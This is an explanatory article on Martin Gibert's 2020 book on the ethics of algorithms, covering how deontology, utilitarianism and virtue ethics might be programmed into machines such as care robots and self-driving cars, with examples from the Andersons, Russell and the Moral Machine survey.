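# Martin Gibert's "Faire la morale aux robots" (2020): argument, structure and reception

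## What is "Faire la morale aux robots", and what question does it ask?

*Faire la morale aux robots* (2020), by Martin Gibert, is a short French-language introduction to the ethics of machines that make decisions. Self-driving cars, virtual assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make choices that people used to make. Some of those choices matter morally, so Gibert asks which moral principles we should program into the machines. He considers three answers from moral philosophy. Programmers could give a machine rules to obey, tell it to aim for the best consequences, or have it imitate virtuous people. Gibert prefers the third option. The title plays on the French idiom *faire la morale à quelqu'un*, which means to lecture someone about how they ought to behave. The subtitle means "an introduction to the ethics of algorithms".

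### The author and the two editions

Gibert is a philosopher who researches AI ethics at the Université de Montréal, where he works with the data science institute IVADO and the Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ), according to his biography in the online review Books and Ideas. Before *Faire la morale aux robots*, he wrote two other books. In *L'imagination en morale* (2014), according to its summary on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, he argues that morality takes imagination as well as reason, because what matters in a situation is often invisible until one reframes it or compares it with how things might have gone. *Voir son steak comme un animal mort* (2015), or "seeing your steak as a dead animal", is about eating animals. He also co-edits *L'Amorce*, a journal that opposes speciesism.

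The Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, drew on a public consultation, and Gibert wrote up part of the results as IVADO's ethics adviser. His *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* covers an online questionnaire on subjects such as privacy, autonomy and democracy, as well as written submissions.

The Montreal publisher Atelier 10 published *Faire la morale aux robots* in 2020 in its Documents collection. The e-book is 95 pages long. The only source for the exact publication day is weak. It is an anonymous web page of snippets from booksellers' sites, *Nouveau projet 17/Faire la morale aux robots Galerie G de BR*, where a snippet apparently from the Quebec bookseller Renaud-Bray gives 9 June 2020.

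Flammarion then published the book in Paris, in its Climats collection, but sources give different dates. The Canadian bookseller Les libraires lists *Faire la morale aux robots* (2020) as a 154-page paperback released on 14 December 2020. But Gibert himself dates the Flammarion edition to 2021, in a footnote to *Automatiser les théories morales* (2021), his article in the philosophy journal *Giornale di filosofia*. PhilPeople and the bibliography of Lethica, at the University of Strasbourg, also give 2021. Another snippet from the anonymous page gives April 2021 and 168 pages. So 2021 is the date to use. The December date may be a provisional one that nobody corrected, though that is a guess.

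The Paris edition may be a reissue of the same text. None of these listings mentions a revised or enlarged edition, and PhilPeople has the same summary for the Flammarion book as the e-book service Perlego has for the Atelier 10 one. The matching summaries are only weak evidence, since publishers often keep an old summary for a new edition. The extra sixty pages or so could come from the typesetting alone.

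### Contents and intended readers

Neither Perlego nor Les libraires lists the book's chapters, but one reviewer describes the order of the argument in a passage preserved on *Nouveau projet 17*. According to the reviewer, Gibert goes through the dominant moral theories to show their limits, then argues that one of them, virtue ethics, may have an advantage. The reviewer adds that Gibert measures this advantage in humility and moderation.

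According to the summary of the Atelier 10 edition, "Faire la morale aux robots" asks which moral principles we want to program into machines. We have to ask this because people design these machines to make their own decisions, and because they will take up more and more room in our lives. The summary also raises the questions of what an artificial moral agent is, whether there are good and bad robots, and how to avoid reproducing the biases and prejudices of the people who design them.

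The book is clearly meant for general readers. It is short, its subtitle promises an introduction, and the summary uses only one piece of philosophical jargon, "artificial moral agent", which it presents as something to be explained. Flammarion's blurb opens with an AI-controlled car that can avoid a child in the road only by running over an old man on the verge. Les libraires mentions military robots, health robots and sex robots among the machines that humanity may have to live with. The university's news service called the book an essay in popular philosophy. Gibert's 2021 article sets out the same line of argument for other philosophers, with citations to the literature.

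Gibert had already addressed this kind of audience in a 2019 talk to librarians. His slides, *Éthique de l'IA*, are organised around four fears: that AI will annihilate humans, replace them, monitor and discriminate against them, or manipulate them. For the first, he paired the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 view that full artificial intelligence could put an end to humanity with his 2016 view that the new tools might undo some of the damage industrialisation has done to nature. For the second, he chose examples to suit the librarians, asking about artists and bibliotherapists.

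He quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on discrimination, who explains that AI can amplify sexism and racism because both are already in the training data, the examples a system learns from. He discussed manipulation by going through the tricks that hold people's attention, such as notifications, endless news feeds and autoplaying videos. His reading list included his own encyclopedia entry on "artificial ethics", which he marked as for the general public.

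The talk was about what AI might do to people. In the book, Gibert takes up a narrower subject that none of the four fears quite captures. A programmer may have to decide what a machine should do in a morally awkward situation, even if nobody is trying to replace or manipulate anyone.

### Choices to make once, and choices to make every time

Gibert explains what is distinctive about this problem most clearly in the 2021 article, with the example of a chatbot. Its makers face moral questions from the start, such as whether it should talk to children in the same way as to adults, whether its voice should be male, female or neutral, and whether it should aim to keep people using it for as long as possible, to improve their lives, or to improve everybody's. Moral theories may help with these questions, but a design team can settle them once and for all. The team might decide to build a chatbot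 for adults, with a neutral voice, that does not capture their attention without good reason, and it could do so without teaching the chatbot any ethics.

Other questions come up again with each user. A suspicious husband with little respect for his wife's privacy asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether she was alone at home today. A small child asks whether Father Christmas exists. May the chatbot lie, or lie by omission? Gibert thinks these questions are harder because the system itself, in some sense, has to decide whether to lie in a particular context.

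Even if designers banned lying in advance, as they might fix any other setting, the chatbot would still have to recognise when it was about to lie. Changing the subject when a child asks about Father Christmas is a borderline case, and declining to answer might well reveal the truth. The machine has to apply the general instruction to the conversation it is having, which is why Gibert speaks of automating morality itself, in addition to making moral decisions about a product.

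The best-known example is the self-driving car in a trolley-type dilemma, where harm is unavoidable and the agent can only choose who suffers it. Gibert uses this example but insists that the need is much wider, and he singles out recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people next. His goal is a machine that acts morally, or at least more morally than a human being ordinarily would, and the second standard is much easier to meet than the first.

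Gibert calls the field the ethics of algorithms, the part of AI ethics that deals with the moral questions raised by programming an algorithm. In IVADO's *ethics and digital intelligence*, a question-and-answer page for the public, he uses two examples to show where the field ends. What a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable and how to configure a social distancing app are both questions for the ethics of algorithms. Whether we should use such cars or apps at all is a question for the broader ethics of AI, which is itself part of the ethics of technology. The chatbot's voice and the question about Father Christmas both fall within the ethics of algorithms because they come up during programming, but only the Father Christmas question calls for a machine that can apply something like a moral theory.

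Gibert takes the term "artificial moral agent" from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008). They argued that automatic systems were nearing a level of complexity that would require them to make moral decisions themselves, with the help of "ethical subroutines", a phrase borrowed from *Star Trek*. For Gibert, an artificial moral agent is a machine whose decisions have moral consequences and which therefore needs moral programming, though it is not itself responsible for what it does. His standard case is a self-driving car that must "choose" (the quotation marks are his) whether to swerve left or right, endangering one person or another.

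### Three theories of right action

If a machine needs moral programming, its programmers need an account of what makes an action right. Gibert turns to three families of theory that philosophers have long debated. In the article, he sorts them by their starting points. He uses "ethics" and "morality" as synonyms, as many English-speaking philosophers do.

In deontology, an action is wrong if it breaks a moral rule or duty, such as the ban on killing or lying, and a good outcome does not by itself excuse the breach. Immanuel Kant is the most famous deontologist.

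Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences. For them, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's counted equally. A utilitarian will therefore accept a lie or a broken promise if enough good comes of it. This is their main disagreement with deontologists.

Virtue ethics focuses on the agent, and Gibert quotes the New Zealand philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who defines an action as right if it is what a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do in the same circumstances. Long before he wrote about robots, he examined this definition in *L'éthique de la vertu et le critère de l'action correcte* (2011), whose abstract is on PhilPeople. There he took up the objections that it sometimes picks out the wrong action and sometimes picks out none.

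The three theories often agree. Gibert's example comes from the Dreyfus affair, the scandal that followed the French army's false conviction of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, for treason in 1894. Suppose a senior officer lied during the affair. A Kantian condemns the lie because lying is wrong in itself. A utilitarian condemns it because it harmed Dreyfus, discredited the army and strengthened antisemitism. A virtue ethicist condemns it because a virtuous person would have been honest.

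The choice of moral theory can change what a machine does, so a programmer cannot simply pick whichever theory is easiest to code. The theories typically diverge when a lie does some good. One example, which Gibert does not work through himself, is a child asking a chatbot whether Father Christmas exists. A strict deontologist would have the chatbot tell the truth. A utilitarian would weigh the child's pleasure against the later disappointment, and might well favour the lie. A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and kind adult would say to a child of that age, and such adults give different answers.

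### The case for leaving moral decisions to humans

A sceptic may ask why a machine should make moral decisions at all. Gibert takes this question seriously in the article and gives the sceptic several arguments.

One objection Gibert considers is that teaching morality to robots looks hopeless. The word "algorithm" comes from the Latinised name of the Persian mathematician al-Khwarizmi, whose steps are said to have first helped judges with complicated inheritance cases. Judges could follow them "like robots" to work out each heir's share. But the law as a whole never became a procedure. It still needs judges with a sense of justice, who can interpret the spirit of a law when the letter fails. Moral philosophy is far less formalised than law. If lawyers still need judgment after centuries of writing rules down, it may be futile, or even dangerous, for philosophers and engineers to try to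 do without it.

The other arguments concern what machines are. A chatbot is not conscious or responsible for its decisions. It would be absurd to blame YouTube's algorithm for a bad recommendation, though reasonable to blame its programmers. Gibert also cites the philosophers Raffaele Rodogno and Marco Nørskov, who point out that robots have no command of the language of reasons. A robot cannot justify what it did, and a self-driving car cannot apologise to a victim's parents. Giving reasons is central to moral life, and Gibert grants that one may regret losing it and that the language of mathematics may never reduce to the language of reasons. Chatbots can now produce a justification or an apology on request, so today the objection would have to be that nobody means the words or takes responsibility for them.

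Gibert replies that refusing to automate morality does not remove the problem. Chatbots and recommendation algorithms are already partly autonomous, and what they do has moral consequences whether or not their programmers thought about ethics. The sceptic is right that they are not full moral agents, but a machine without consciousness or responsibility can still run someone over, and that is enough to make its programming a moral matter. At the end of the article, Gibert writes that one can maintain on principle that morality is essentially human, but that this will not much help the person who has to program an answer to the question about Father Christmas.

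It seems right that the people who build the machine remain responsible for it, and that they can't escape this responsibility by refusing to think about what it will do. But this answer is less convincing to a sceptic who would rather keep machines out of such situations altogether, and who would not sell a talking assistant to families with small children. By Gibert's division, that sceptic is asking a question in the ethics of AI, about whether to use the machine at all. The ethics of algorithms starts only once somebody has decided to use it.

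He acknowledges that this earlier decision is not always a good one. On the IVADO page he says that there are many ethical arguments against self-driving cars, including the environmental impact of developing yet another individual means of transport, and that nobody can simply label an AI system "ethical". Ideally, he adds, a car would never have to choose between two victims, but one cannot rule it out. A human driver in the same accident has no time to think, so the car's behaviour might be less bad than the driver's, even if it leaves us dissatisfied.

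## Can a robot be programmed with moral rules, or told to maximise well-being?

To build such a machine, a programmer has to turn a moral theory into code. In his 2021 article, Gibert argues that each of the three theories has an affinity with a particular AI technique. Deontology goes with expert systems, in which people write out a specialist's know-how as a structured set of rules. Utilitarianism goes with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Virtue ethics goes with supervised learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples that people have labelled.

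An action either breaks a moral rule or it doesn't, much as the condition in a program's "if" statement is either true or false. Well-being comes in degrees, and maximising it looks a lot like maximising an objective function, the quantity that an engineer sets a learning program to increase.

Only Gibert's article can safely be credited with this pairing of moral theories and AI techniques. In it, he cites the book for the term "ethics of algorithms" and for his design for a virtuous self-driving car, but not for the pairing. The publisher's summary of the book doesn't mention any AI technique either. The article describes the field between 2019 and 2021, when, in his view, researchers' enthusiasm had moved from expert systems to reinforcement learning.

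### A care robot with three duties

Gibert's example of a rule-following machine is NAO, a small humanoid robot. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and her husband Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed it to remind patients to take their medicine, and described the result in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). NAO could walk up to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email a supervisor, usually a doctor. The moral difficulty is deciding when the robot should insist, because the patients are responsible adults and nagging them may mean treating them like children.

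According to Gibert, the Andersons gave NAO three duties in order of priority. It must not endanger the patient's life, it must respect the patient's wishes, and it must help the patient take the medicine. He says that a fairly simple chain of conditionals follows from this. He doesn't write the chain out, but it might run like this:

1. If the patient has taken the medicine, do nothing. If not, go to step 2.
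2. If going without the medicine puts the patient's life in danger, insist, and alert the doctor if that fails. If not, go to step 3.
3. If the patient has refused the medicine, accept the refusal. If not, go to step 4.
4. Remind the patient.

An imaginary patient refuses his heart tablet on Monday morning. One missed dose won't kill him, so NAO gets to step 3 and leaves him alone. If he refuses again on Tuesday and Wednesday, step 2 has to take over at some point, but the three duties don't specify when. If the doctor has entered a limit of two days, NAO starts insisting on Wednesday, whereas with a limit of four days it would still be respecting his wishes. This is why Gibert says that programming rules often means setting thresholds too. He suggests, for instance, that it might be acceptable for the robot to insist one time in four with patients who forget their pills, but no more often.

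The real NAO used quantities that change over time for this. As the Andersons explain in Scientific American, the doctor enters the time of the dose, the maximum harm from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the drug's maximum benefit and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as the hours pass. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes preferable to keeping quiet, and it contacts the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

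That last condition doesn't fit Gibert's order of priority. In the Scientific American article, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would "severely violate the duty of promoting patient welfare". So helping the patient, which Gibert ranks last, can override the patient's wishes if enough is at stake. Suppose a woman refuses a treatment that would probably let her walk again. Her life isn't in danger, so NAO has to drop the subject under Gibert's ranking, but it should challenge her decision under the Andersons' principle.

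The Andersons used a learning algorithm to derive this general principle from cases in which people had already judged what was right, then coded it into the robot. According to *Machine Ethics in Scientific American* (2010), a post on the blog Moral Machines, NAO was the first robot to run on their earlier work on an eldercare program called EthEl. For EthEl, the Andersons scored each duty from −2 to +2, which left eighteen possible cases of their dilemma. After training on only four of them, the algorithm found a principle that gave the ethicists' answer in the other fourteen.

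NAO, Gibert's main example of a hand-written system, relies partly on learning from cases, the technique he assigns to virtue ethics. It is still fair to call NAO a deontological robot, since the finished machine applies an explicit principle about duties. But people can also derive rules through machine learning or write a utilitarian program by hand. Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics*, point out that the Andersons themselves discussed in 2007 how a machine could calculate the total net pleasure of an act. Gibert claims only an affinity between theories and techniques, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger.

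### Which rules, with what weight, and with what exceptions?

NAO had only one task. Gibert sees three difficulties in using rules for more than that, and the first is choosing the rules. Kant, for example, held that the ban on lying applies even when a lie would save a life, and the writer Benjamin Constant attacked him for it. A programmer would have to take a side. Gibert thinks philosophers, even deontologists alone, are unlikely to agree on a precise list of norms, so nobody can expect a robot to have rules for every morally risky situation.

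The Andersons reply in Scientific American that machines usually work in a limited domain where most ethicists would agree about particular cases, and that where ethicists disagree, the machine shouldn't decide alone. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, doubts that there are experts in ethics as there are in other fields. She would ask the people in care, their relatives and their carers which values matter to them. She also finds the three duties too coarse, since they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity and privacy. The Andersons' reply seems good enough for pill reminders, but it doesn't help with the question about Father Christmas, on which sensible adults disagree.

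The second difficulty is how to combine several rules. The Andersons took their approach from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have *prima facie* duties, each of which binds us unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Ross listed seven: keeping faith (which includes honesty and promises), making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. He compared a moral decision to adding vectors. Each duty pulls towards or away from an action, and what we should do depends on the sum. Gibert says that to program this, one needs to know which duties are involved and the direction and strength of each.

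Adding arrows differs from ranking duties because a large enough benefit to the patient can outweigh respect for the patient's wishes in a sum, but not in a strict ranking that puts those wishes first. Gibert introduces NAO with Ross's sum but then describes a ranking. The Andersons' robot is closer to the sum, and they regard weighing duties as the central problem for any theory like Ross's. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they warned that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them rationalise what suits them, and hoped that a computer could help to find an objective principle. The later *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) is more elaborate. It uses seven duties and a table of scores for actions such as reminding, warning and notifying, with inputs that include a low battery and a patient who has stopped moving.

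Misselhorn objects that the learned principle stays rigid once it is in the robot, so even a good set of weights may not suit everyone. One old person is afraid of falling ill alone and would welcome being checked on, while another would find it infuriating, but the robot treats them alike. She proposes a system that starts from a fixed framework of values and then learns how its user ranks those values.

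The third difficulty would remain even if everybody agreed on the rules and their weights. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality consists of general principles. Killing is generally wrong, but one may kill in self-defence, and there are exceptions to that exception. In Ross's terms, Gibert writes, particularists think the arrows change length and direction from one situation to the next. Reminding a patient who has forgotten his tablet is kind, but the same reminder may be cruel to a dying patient who has calmly decided to stop treatment. A programmer who adds an exception for the dying will soon need another for a dying patient who has changed her mind.

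Doat (2024) argues in *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* that acting ethically sometimes means breaking with accepted norms and inventing new ones. A fully ethical program would therefore need rules for rewriting its own rules, and he doubts that such rules exist.

Misselhorn cites the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who accept that exceptionless principles can't capture the whole of morality but think they can still capture part of it. That is enough for a robot with one job. Gibert largely agrees. He calls NAO a proof of concept with modest ambitions and concludes that automated deontology seems to work mainly in a controlled environment, where a few well-defined rules cover the decisions. Akrout and Steinbauer agree about the limits and argue that finding the right principles becomes intractable in cases as complex as self-driving cars. Rules have one easily undervalued advantage.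 A robot that follows an explicit principle can cite it when asked for a justification, and an inspector can read the principle beforehand.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Gibert presents utilitarianism as a way to avoid the particularist's objection. If a program learns how to reach a goal, nobody has to list the rules and their exceptions in advance, which he says should silence the particularists. They would probably soon object again, because "maximise well-being" is itself a general principle. Gibert admits that particularism threatens every moral theory, though deontology is the most exposed.

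Gibert turns to Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) for a developed plan. Russell is a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, and Gibert reads the second half of his book as an attempt to program preference utilitarianism, which measures people's well-being by how far they get what they prefer. Russell takes this version of utilitarianism from the economist John Harsanyi.

In Russell's proposal, the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out not knowing what they are. It learns about them by watching what people do, for example through inverse reinforcement learning. This method works back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the engineer supplies the reward and the program finds the behaviour that earns it. Russell thinks a machine could in principle build a separate model for each of the billions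 of people on Earth, and notes that Facebook already handled more than two billion profiles.

When people want different things, the machine maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the numbers that represent how strongly each of them prefers each outcome. For an action *a* that affects *n* people:

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is the utility of action *a* for person *i*, and wᵢ is that person's weight. An impartial machine gives everyone the same weight. When someone's utility is uncertain, it uses the expected value.

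Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that a care robot has to choose what three residents will watch on a shared television.

| | Quiz show | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 1 |
| Bruno | 2 | 6 |
| Chloé | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The robot puts on the film. Suppose instead that it doesn't know Chloé well, and thinks the film is equally likely to give her 5 points or 1. Her expected utility falls to 3 and the film's total to 10, so the quiz show wins. But the robot could do better by asking her, which it would have no reason to do if it were sure of its estimate. Half the time she would say that she loves the film, and the total would be 12. The other half, the robot would choose the quiz show and the total would be 11. The average is 11.5, so the robot should ask as long as the question lowers total well-being by less than half a point.

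Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add utilities up rather than combine them in some other way. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* explains its assumptions. If the machine's choices meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and it never goes against a preference that everybody shares, then it must maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so treating people equally is a further moral choice. It also assumes that people agree about the facts. If they have different beliefs about what will happen, a machine with fixed weights can choose a plan that all of them think is worse than some alternative.

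Gibert's account of the design matches Russell's own words, but Gibert treats utilitarianism as more central to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the machine's uncertainty "crucial" to building systems that are provably beneficial to humans. He argues that we can't necessarily spell out our values, so we need technologies that respond to them "whatever they are". His main worry is keeping control of very capable machines, and a machine with a single owner could follow Russell's plan without adding up anybody's utilities. Utilitarianism comes in when a machine serves several people, which Russell discusses in a chapter called "Complications: Us".

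### Preferences that change, mislead or do harm

The usual objections to preference utilitarianism still apply when a machine does the calculating, and Gibert goes through several quickly. One is that people's preferences change. Russell's machine can partly cope with this because it keeps revising its estimates. But if a smoker wants a cigarette tonight and will wish next year that she had quit, the machine can't learn from more observation which preference to serve.

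Preferences can also be irrational or short-sighted. Gibert says that Russell proposes several ways to filter out the irrational ones. To do this, the machine has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing someone's behaviour isn't enough to do this without knowing how rational the person is. A patient who keeps missing his pills may want to be healthy but be forgetful, or he may not want the pills and be acting rationally. His behaviour fits both explanations. The designers have to add assumptions about the mistakes people make, and some of these will be moral.

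The objection Gibert stresses most is that some preferences are sadistic. In the television example, Alice might get only 3 of her 8 points from liking the quiz show and the other 5 from watching Bruno's disappointment. The quiz show won by 11 to 10 when the robot was unsure about Chloé, but without the 5 points for spite it would lose by 6 to 10. Russell concedes that machines may have to treat people differently if those people actively want others to suffer. Harsanyi had already gone further in the 1977 essay that Gibert cites, where he excludes sadism, envy and malice from the sum.

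This seems the right answer, but nothing in the sum itself justifies leaving out Alice's 5 points. Somebody has to decide beforehand that certain pleasures don't count, and that decision looks a lot like a moral rule. The designer then has to choose the rule and define its limits, for example by deciding whether enjoying a rival's loss at cards counts as malice. These are the same problems that made deontology hard to program.

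The neglect of rights, which Gibert mentions only in passing, is at least as serious. Suppose twenty residents are curious about a neighbour's medical file. Each would gain 1 point of well-being from reading it, and she would lose 15. The total is a gain of 5 points, so the robot hands over the file. In Scientific American, the Andersons similarly object that the classical utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill has trouble with justice and can sacrifice one person to the majority. In their example, a robot gives the television remote to one resident because the other watched her favourite show the day before, a reason that adding up today's pleasures would miss.

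In a passage that Gibert quotes in a footnote, Russell replies that we build machines to bring about consequences, and that it makes little sense to have them follow moral rules if the results are highly undesirable for humanity. He says rules and virtues still matter, but a utilitarian justifies them by their consequences. He could therefore tell the robot to keep the file private, because nobody would trust a care home that leaked medical records. A deontologist will answer that the neighbour's privacy shouldn't depend on that calculation. Gibert also mentions the philosopher Derek Leben, who proposes a "maximin" principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome for anyone is the least bad. That would protect the file, but it abandons the goal of maximising total well-being.

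Finally, Gibert finds the approach so quantitative that the human being seems to disappear from the decision. This criticism is a little unfair to Russell, whose machine depends on people for everything it learns about what to do. But the machine learns from Alice in the same way as from anyone else, and unless its designers intervene, it gives no more weight to a kind person's wishes than to a cruel person's.

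## Why does Gibert propose robots that imitate virtuous people?

Russell's machine learns from everyone, so its designers have to deal with any cruel preferences it picks up. In his 2021 article, Gibert suggests that they could instead choose whom it learns from, for example by leaving out the preferences of psychopaths or giving more weight to those of virtuous people. This is the idea behind the virtuous robot, which learns from admirable people and does what they would do.

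### From admirable people to training data

Gibert starts from Hursthouse's definition of right action, which a programmer can't apply without knowing who is virtuous. To identify virtuous people, he turns to the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Her "exemplarist" theory bases morality on exemplars, people admirable enough to serve as models, and holds that we find them by following our admiration. We don't need a definition of virtue first, just as people could point to gold long before they knew its chemistry. Gibert adds that tradition can help if we look critically at what people say about moral saints such as Jesus or the Buddha.

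He then turns to supervised learning, in which a program learns to recognise a moose from thousands or even millions of labelled photos. A child needs only two or three photos, but the program may end up making fewer mistakes than a person. Nobody has to tell the program what a moose looks like. Similarly, a robot with enough examples of how kind people act may not need a definition of kindness.

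Gibert takes his most concrete example from the South African researcher Bongani Andy Mabaso. A robot is teaching a class when a pupil disrupts the lesson, and it should respond as a morally admirable teacher would. Its designers therefore collect video recordings of similar incidents, each with a numerical rating of how well the teacher handled it. The robot learns which responses earn high ratings. Mabaso argues that learning from an example is an easier computational problem than programming a robot to grasp abstract concepts. A community, whether a school district or a nation, can also choose its own good teachers as models.

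Gibert expects people to trust such robots more readily than other robots, since most of us would like the robots around us to be honest, wise and kind. He also wonders whether a chatbot would be better company if it learned to talk from people more virtuous than average.

Other researchers had already proposed machines of this kind. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), Govindarajulu and colleagues argued for learning from exemplars, partly because virtuous people have stable characters and a robot like them might be easier to understand. Their formal logic, as *Virtues for AI* explains, describes an agent that admires someone's actions and then acquires that person's traits. Berberich and Diepold proposed in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) that imitating exemplars could solve the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's goals match human values. Gibert's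 proposal is more distinctive in how it handles disagreement between exemplars.

### Can good examples prevent bias?

The publisher's summary of Gibert's book includes a question about bias. Choosing better examples looks like a promising answer, since a machine can learn prejudice from its training data.

In *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, Pencolé (2021) explains how this happens with COMPAS, a program that helps American judges decide on release by estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The company behind it denied using race. But race correlates with other facts about people, most obviously where they live, and a learning program looks for the strongest correlations. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS put black people at a disadvantage and tended to give white people lower risk scores. Pencolé adds that such a program learns from cases that judges decided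 in an unequal society, so it tends to reproduce the inequality.

Judges are also people whom a community might choose as exemplars. Mabaso's robot could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district's most admired teachers send black pupils out of the room after 20% of disruptions, and white pupils after 10% of equally serious ones. Each recording might look reasonable and get a good rating, because the difference only shows up over hundreds of lessons. The robot could still learn this bias, and the people who rate the recordings may share it.

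Selecting good people therefore helps with open prejudice but does much less about prejudice that decent people don't notice in themselves. To catch that kind, somebody has to compare how the teachers treat different groups, which requires a standard of fairness that admiration alone doesn't supply.

### A child or an old man

Gibert develops his proposal through the example of a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident and must run over either a child or an old man. He says the design comes from the book, but the figures below come from his article.

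Gibert says a deontologist would probably have the car draw lots, since the child and the old man have the same rights and discrimination by age is unjust. He associates this approach with a German transport commission that reported in 2017, but the lottery is his own inference. In *Voitures autonomes*, an article for the newspaper Libération, Bonnefon (2017) reported that the commission rejected choosing victims by age or sex. Drawing lots would respect that ban, but so would a car that always brakes in its own lane, whoever is in front of it.

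A utilitarian would give more weight to the child, who probably has many more years of well-being ahead. Gibert admits that this greatly simplifies the theory.

For the virtuous car, he imagines testing a group of exemplars with plenty of thought experiments. Suppose 50% of them say that the car should save the child, 30% say that it should draw lots, and 20% say that it should save the old man. Gibert would have the car reproduce these proportions. It would save the child in half of such accidents, draw lots in 30% of them and save the old man in the remaining 20%. If the lots are fair, the child's chance of survival is:

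0.50 + (0.30 × 0.50) = 0.65

| How the car decides | Child survives | Old man survives |
|---|---|---|
| Draws lots | 50% | 50% |
| Maximises well-being | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the exemplars' most common answer | 100% | 0% |
| Copies the exemplars' proportions | 65% | 35% |

With these numbers, always following the most common answer would give the same result as utilitarianism, and half of the exemplars would have no influence. Gibert wants the program to respect the diversity of their views. He accepts that chance makes each decision unpredictable, but thinks the proportions preserve a form of fairness.

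It isn't obvious that a virtuous person would choose this method. One way to defend it is to imagine that the car picks an exemplar at random just before the accident and follows her answer. Whatever the car does, at least one virtuous person would have done the same, which seems to satisfy Hursthouse's definition.

The exemplars could still object to the policy as a whole. Those who would draw lots want the child and the old man to have equal chances, but the old man gets only 35%. Those who would save the child will think that the car does the wrong thing in more than a third of these accidents. So it would make sense to also ask them all what a car should do when virtuous people disagree. They might choose Gibert's method, a simple lottery or a majority vote.

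A car that copies the proportions of people's answers also copies their mistakes. If 2% of the answers come from people who misread the question, the car will act on those answers in 2% of such accidents, whereas a majority vote would exclude them.

The method also gives up one attraction of virtue, which is that virtuous people usually behave consistently. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that earlier systems that only learn from examples lose the consistency and predictability of a virtuous agent. The loss is limited in the car's case because, although nobody can predict what it will do in a particular accident, an inspector can check the percentages before it goes on the road.

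### Why ask exemplars rather than everyone?

Researchers had already tried asking the general public through the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. It shows visitors a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and they choose the one they prefer. The outcomes vary in whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and who the victims are. The twenty types of character include a pregnant woman, a female doctor and a dog, according to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017).

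By October 2017, Bonnefon, who worked on the project, was reporting nearly 4 million users. The main results appeared in Nature in 2018 and covered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (Dumouchel 2019, *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*). People strongly preferred saving the young over the old, and Gibert cites this as evidence that saving the child is many people's first intuition.

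Pencolé reports that participants, on average, favoured thin people over fat people, executives over homeless people and women over men. The preference for the young was much stronger in South America than in East Asia. Young, educated and fairly well-off men were overrepresented among the participants, so the survey doesn't even represent everyone's views.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used an earlier set of about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to build a system that decides by aggregating their preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this approach and finds problems of fairness between groups. The car would describe each option as a list of features, score it using weights averaged over the participants, and pick the one with the highest score. If the average favours the child even slightly, the car saves the child every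 time.

Gibert changes this in two ways. He would survey only virtuous people, and he would have the car choose each option in proportion to how many of them chose it. An engineer could adopt either change without the other. But a car that copied the proportions of the general public's answers, for instance, would sometimes run over a homeless person to save an executive. Restricting the survey to virtuous people is supposed to prevent that.

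But someone has to decide who counts as an exemplar. If the designers reject an otherwise generous and brave candidate because she would save the executive, they have made a moral judgment of their own before the survey begins. The survey can still help if they have no firm view, as may be the case with the child and the old man, and want to know what thoughtful people think. However, it can only settle questions on which they are prepared to accept more than one answer. Choosing exemplars by admiration isn't neutral either, because people also admire charm, success and those who share their opinions.

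*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more general objection to the Moral Machine. People's preferences are facts about them and may reflect personal desires or prejudice, so adding them up doesn't show what is ethical. A virtue ethicist has a better reply to this than an ordinary pollster, because Hursthouse defines the right action as what a virtuous person would do. The reply works only if the people surveyed are virtuous and their answers match what they would do.

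That second condition is doubtful. Pencolé points out that people's answers to these questions change with the wording, and even when they read the questions in a foreign language. People answering at a desk also lack the emotions they would feel in a real accident. This is a problem for Gibert because he thinks virtuous people's emotions may help them see what matters in a situation. Mabaso's robot avoids the problem by learning from recordings of what teachers actually did. The car can't do the same, because nobody has thousands of recordings of admirable people in fatal accidents.

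### Is the accident really a dilemma?

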